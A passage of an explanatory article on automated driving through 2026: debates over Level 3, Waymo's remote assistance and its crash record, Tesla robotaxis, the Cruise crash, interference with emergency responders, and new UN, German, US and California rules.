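In December 2026, none of these companies appears to be selling new Level 3 cars to private buyers. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, confirmed in late November that BMW no longer offered its system, though development continues. Mercedes-Benz's April list of its driving functions, *MB.DRIVE* (2026), includes none at Level 3. In China, Changan's general manager expects mass production by 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026), and Volkswagen plans to start deliveries there in the second half of that year.

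### The argument for skipping Level 3

Critics of Level 3 doubt that any carmaker should ask a distracted person to take over a moving car. Jalopnik's 2021 article *Mercedes-Benz' Claims To Have Level 3 Automated Driving* argued that Level 3 could be worse than Level 2, whose drivers are at least supposed to be watching. It also objected that Mercedes's Drive Pilot would stop in its lane with its hazard lights on if nobody responded. On this view, a company should keep the driver fully involved until it can build a car that never needs a driver.

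Developing a Level 3 system can cost up to $1.5 billion, about twice as much as Level 2, according to Fleetpoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy*. If a Level 3 car must detect every hazard, handle its own failures and stop by itself, the company has already done much of the work for Level 4, but the driver must still stay awake to take over on request.

Reports differ on whether Mercedes will continue with Level 3. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, admitted that the company had been "too early" with Drive Pilot and named Level 4 as the next big step, some time after 2030. Perez, in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, took this to mean that Mercedes would skip Level 3. However, Auto.cz reported that the company's head of driver assistance had said in June that it was not giving up Level 3, and that Burzer spoke in October of a new version in the coming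 years. This version would work at up to 130 km/h and in more kinds of weather.

Defenders of Level 3 reply that safety does not depend on a quick response, because the vehicle stops itself if the driver does not respond. The UN rule requires the system to handle sudden hazards alone, which supports their argument. The driver is needed mostly for problems that develop more slowly, such as reaching the end of the permitted road. Stopping in a lane is also much less dangerous in a traffic jam, where all the Level 3 cars sold so far have mainly operated, than on an open motorway.

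A fallback user can make such stops much rarer. Suppose a car reaches its limits once every ten hours and its user responds to 99 of every 100 requests to take over. The car would stop on the road once in 1,000 hours. Without a user, it would stop every ten hours, which no operator of driverless vehicles could accept. A company could therefore sell a useful Level 3 car well before it could make the same car reliable enough for Level 4.

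The reply is weaker at higher speeds. A car that stops in a live motorway lane at night is like the unlit obstacle in the earlier example, except that it has hazard lights, and the drivers behind may be using Level 2 systems and not paying attention. The UN rule reduces this risk by requiring cars that drive themselves at higher speeds to be able to change lanes while stopping, but this doesn't help where there is no hard shoulder or the next lane is full.

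The automatic stop also protects only against drivers who fail to respond, not those who respond too soon. A driver who looks up, grabs the wheel after two and a half seconds and swerves has switched off a system that was still in control of the car. Liang and colleagues found evidence that people with little time tend to overreact. The regulation's attention check may stop some of them, but a car can only confirm that drivers are looking at the road, not that they understand what is happening on it.

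Crash records can't yet settle the argument, because carmakers have sold few of these cars and owners could use the systems mainly in slow traffic. Nobody has yet put on sale a Level 3 car that can drive itself at 130 km/h, which would depend much more on good handovers.

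## Driverless operation and the people who remain, 2017 to 2026

In November 2017 Waymo began running cars on public roads near Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat. By July 2026 it had driverless cars in 11 American cities, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). The person behind the wheel of a Level 3 car can take over when there is a problem, but the operator of a driverless taxi needs another fallback because the passenger may be blind or asleep, or the car may be empty.

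### What replaces the driver as fallback

Operators rely partly on duplicate equipment. If a steering computer fails once in 10,000 hours and the car then needs one minute to stop safely, an independent backup with the same failure rate has a 1 in 600,000 chance of failing in that minute. The car would therefore lose both about once in 6 billion hours. But a shared software flaw or power failure could disable both computers far more often.

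Operators also restrict the operational design domain. For example, none of the five areas in Waymo's crash data gets much snow, so its cars there have rarely had to find snow-covered lanes.

If a trip can't continue, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, usually pulling over. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Senator Edward Markey that a lorry should still reach safety, for instance by pulling off the freeway, if remote staff do not answer its request for help.

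Those remote staff are the last part of the fallback, for situations that the car can wait out but can't interpret.

### A question about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

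The car then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

The car had stopped correctly but drove on because a person made a mistake. In its letter to Markey, Waymo explained that its driving system can reject bad suggestions. In one example, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. This safeguard works when the car can detect the danger itself. In Austin, the car had requested help with something its system was uncertain about, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

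Senator Edward J. Markey's office cited the incident in *Remote Back Seat Operators* as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances, and asked whether the agent had an American driving licence. About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines and need only a local licence, but this agent was in Michigan. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after similar incidents. The NTSB is still investigating.

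Most requests are more routine. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how an agent may check whether the car is clean or propose a path around an obstruction. If the car still can't continue, roadside staff collect it. Waymo's agents take the next request from a queue rather than watching particular cars. They usually answer within seconds, while the car keeps driving or waits. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

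All seven companies that Markey asked refused to disclose how often their cars need help, so the rate is still unknown. Waymo called it a trade secret. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number of agents on duty at about 70 for 3,000 cars, which together drive more than four million miles a week. That is roughly one hour of an agent's time for every 340 miles. If each request took 30 seconds and agents were busy half the time, the fleet could be getting help every six miles or so. Requests could therefore be frequent even though there are too few agents for each car to have its own supervisor.

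Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate, while accepting that remote staff may be an important safeguard.

### Advice and remote driving

Delay matters much less when remote staff advise a car than when they drive it. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from the Philippines. With the longer delay, a remote driver would see the road a quarter of a second late, and the car would receive each command another quarter of a second later. At 50 km/h the car would travel 7 metres in that half second, not counting the driver's own reaction time.

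Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 they had used it only in training.

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and can then drive at up to 10 mph. They can move a car that is blocking a lane without waiting for somebody to arrive, but remote driving has led to crashes. In July 2025 a remote operator drove a Tesla robotaxi up a kerb and into a metal fence, and in January 2026 another drove one into a construction barricade at about 9 mph, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Both cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers.

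Critics doubt that the line between advice and driving is so clear. The safety engineer Philip Koopman argued in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a person who supplies a single additional input may count as a driver. On that view, a Waymo car might drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds whenever it requests help. SAE International's taxonomy treats advice as separate from driving, even when a helper identifies an object as an empty bag. But recognising what is on the road is part of the dynamic driving task, and in Austin the car's next move depended on a person doing so correctly. Koopman's argument is stronger when a helper has to identify what is on the road than when the helper suggests a detour.

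### Waymo's crash record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, a third of them in Phoenix. Waymo compares the crashes it has reported to NHTSA with police records of human drivers in the same areas. It counts every crash in which one of its cars made contact, whether the car was moving or stopped and whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Crashes expected with average human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% range |
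|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury in a crash between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The ranges allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human benchmark as exact, so they are slightly too narrow. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain reductions this large.

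A biased comparison is a more serious possibility, because Waymo did the analysis itself. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. This openness protects against arithmetic errors and hidden crashes better than against a poor choice of benchmark.

Waymo raised the injury-crash rate for human drivers because police never hear about an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo did not adjust the rates for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons slightly less favourable to its cars.

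Waymo weights the human crash rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others. The resulting benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.86. Its rate is therefore 90 per cent below the benchmark in San Francisco and 65 per cent below it in Los Angeles, and most of the difference between those reductions comes from the benchmarks. Waymo can't adjust the benchmark for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also leaves out freeways.

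Human-driven cars are older on average than driverless ones, and some of their drivers are drunk, which complicates safety comparisons. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, accounted for vehicle age when comparing liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the difference.

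Empty cars could also bias the injury comparison, because a taxi between fares has no occupants to hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the reduction in airbag-deployment crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars from 2021 to 2024, using reports from every company that files them. If driverless cars are especially good at avoiding crashes at junctions, those should make up a smaller share of their crashes. The pattern agrees with Waymo's. This method needs no mileage data, but it can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

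The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets is therefore strong. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, and Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for them because its cars have not driven far enough. At the 2025 national rate, human driving over the same distance would lead to about three deaths. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have one or none about 20 per cent of the time. (The national rate includes rural roads and motorways, so it is only a rough guide.)

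Waymo fails the simplest safety test, a record with no deaths, if the test counts every fatal crash involving its cars. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Such a crash is weak evidence about Waymo's software, but researchers who exclude it must also exclude blameless human drivers from the benchmark.

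Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence about the crashes human drivers have, but they can't reveal new kinds that only a computer would cause.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with an employee in a front seat to supervise. On 22 January 2026 it began offering rides without a supervisor in "a few" cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). That September it added the two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors.

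The early record mostly covers cars with monitors. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) counted 14 crashes, and Fortune (2026) estimated that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles, which works out to one crash every 57,000 miles. Fortune concluded that the cars did much worse than human drivers. But companies must report even light contact by an automated car, while American police records omit most minor crashes, so the crash rates for automated cars and human drivers are not directly comparable.

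Comparing injury crashes would be fairer, but 800,000 miles is too short a distance to do so reliably. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, average drivers would have had two or three injury crashes over that distance, so a fleet with none might be much safer or merely lucky. A good record with monitors also would not prove that the cars can do without them. To show that, Tesla would need to publish its driverless miles separately, along with the crashes in them.

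In October 2026 NHTSA also began evaluating a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools and is supported so far by three videos (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco until a crash on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull the car over, a routine response to a minor crash. The car dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

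The car dragged her while performing a manoeuvre meant to lower the risk. A human driver might also have hit her, but would probably have known she was there and kept the car still. Cruise pointed out that the other driver had caused the first collision. It recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would remain stationary in such cases.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by not disclosing the dragging. Regulators depend heavily on a company's recordings and honesty when there is no driver to interview. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete reports and admitted in a separate criminal case that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding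 the robotaxi business that December.

Later, in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braking from 17 mph hit a child, who had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane, and a remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. A remote employee therefore did part of what a driver is supposed to do after a collision.

### Stalled cars and blocked ambulances

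Remote assistance can fail when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. By about 5 p.m. there were so many requests that responses slowed, and some cars sat waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service just before 6 p.m.

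Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that its cars had stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times in the affected area, though not always because of dark signals. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or others had to move the rest manually, and Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved.

Such a queue can form quickly. In an invented example, 70 agents who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 8,400 requests an hour. If the cars send 10,000 in an hour, 1,600 are waiting at the end of it, and the newest will wait more than 11 minutes. On an ordinary day the cars' requests are independent of one another, but a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. Human drivers also slow down in a blackout, but each can decide for themselves how to cross a junction.

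Waymo replied that the cars had handled most dark traffic signals correctly and that the event did not require new rules. It has added an alert for sudden surges in requests from its cars, and a way to notify the cars that an area has lost power so that they send fewer requests.

Emergency crews had complained about driverless cars for years. In June 2023 a Cruise car stopped a block from a mass shooting in San Francisco, and crews had to use the next lane (Streetsblog USA, *Advocates Call on Congress to Put the Brakes on Reckless Autonomous Vehicle*, 2023). At another shooting, in Austin in 2026, a police officer had to climb into a Waymo and drive it into a parking garage. The officer took about 30 seconds to get in and nearly another minute, while talking to Waymo, to switch off the automation and move the car. Waymo told Axios that the whole episode lasted less than three minutes (*Shooting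 chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, 2026), but that is a long time for an officer at a shooting.

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the idea that these were rare "edge cases" and summoned developers to explain their solutions. The letter named no company, but according to Axios, Waymo was clearly the target.

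Waymo's crash comparison leaves out almost all of these harms because it counts only crashes that involve contact with its cars. It excludes delayed ambulances and crashes in which a driver swerves around a stalled taxi and hits something else. The large fall in injuries suggests that these harms are smaller than the benefit, but nobody has measured them well enough to say by how much.

### Rules for vehicles without drivers

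Germany passed a law for driverless vehicles in 2021, well before there was a UN rule. A vehicle may operate only in an area that the local authorities have approved, and a "technical supervisor" must be available to help it from outside, but doesn't have to watch it continuously. If the vehicle can't go on without breaking a traffic rule, it must stop in a minimal risk condition and propose a manoeuvre, which the supervisor can assess and approve. The supervisor must also switch the automation off when necessary and contact the passengers after a stop. The owner's insurance must cover the supervisor's liability.

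The supervisor's work resembles that of Waymo's agents, but German law assigns it to an identifiable person with defined duties. A supervisor in Germany could still make the same mistake as the agent in Novi, though it would be clearer afterwards who was responsible for the decision.

The UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules come in two versions: UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve a model before sale and accept one another's approvals, and a parallel global technical regulation, for countries such as the United States that write agreed requirements into their own law. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) said Regulation No. 185 was expected to take effect within about a month, but its underlying treaty normally gives governments six months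 to object.

The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also have a company-wide system for managing safety and report on how its vehicles perform after sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the rules depend more on these requirements than on tests with fixed pass marks. A fixed set of tests might never include a blackout or a person trapped under the car. But an authority that relies on a safety case needs enough expertise to challenge the company that wrote it.

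The forum also amended about ninety older regulations, partly to allow vehicles without driver's controls. The United States is trying to make similar changes. In a strategy dated 3 September 2026, which creates no binding duties, the Department of Transportation promises to modernise the federal vehicle standards and begin work on performance standards for automated driving, Legal 500 reported. NHTSA has separately proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in self-driving cars, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* (2026).

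For now, a company whose car doesn't meet the standards can apply for an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox received one in July 2026 for its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel. Tesla instead certified that its Cybercab complies. On the day the Cybercab went into service, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how far Tesla had relied on treating some standards as inapplicable (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Google had made a similar argument ten years earlier, and NHTSA had answered that a car without a foot-operated brake did not comply. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* reported that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, saw no reasonable reading of the standards under which the Cybercab could comply.

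California has concentrated on the people outside the car. Since July 2026, operators have had to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds, fit each car with a two-way voice link, and direct their fleets out of an area within two minutes of an official message. From July 2028, Senate Bill 1246 also requires operators to send local technicians who can move a stuck vehicle, and lets cities seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. Waymo said the Austin car was in the way for less than three minutes, which is far below that limit.

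The law also responds to failures like the San Francisco blackout by requiring operators to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they may have at once. That may not be enough, because a company with ample capacity can still have too few people to answer requests. Waymo described a surge in requests and slow answers during the blackout, not a shortage of bandwidth.

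### The careful driver as the standard

Regulation No. 185 requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. China's standard and the UN's Level 3 rule contain similar tests, and Britain's 2024 Act refers to "careful and competent human drivers". A competent driver is sober, watches the road and obeys the law, so this standard is higher than Waymo's benchmark, which uses the average driver.

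Researchers can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Police only note whether a driver in a crash was drunk or distracted. Waymo gives this as its reason for using the crash rate of all drivers instead.

If careful drivers crash half as often as average ones, a rough calculation shows that comparing Waymo with careful drivers instead of average ones would lower its reduction in serious-injury crashes from 95 to about 90 per cent, and in all injury crashes from 82 to about 64 per cent. In front-to-rear crashes Waymo would be no better than the careful driver, though those include cases where someone else ran into the back of a Waymo.

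Engineers can also apply the standard to one situation at a time. Waymo models an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard and checks in simulation whether its software would do at least as well. The UN's formula for a car cutting in works similarly. This method suits emergencies that depend on reaction time and braking, which engineers can put into an equation. How a driver should respond to an officer waving traffic away from a fire is harder to put into one.

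A car could therefore have fewer injuries per mile than the careful driver and still fail at something almost any careful driver can do, such as keeping out of an ambulance's way. Regulators who use only the average would accept that car. NHTSA was stricter in its July letter, which described a vehicle that can't deal safely with emergency crews as a danger to the public, without reference to its crash rate.
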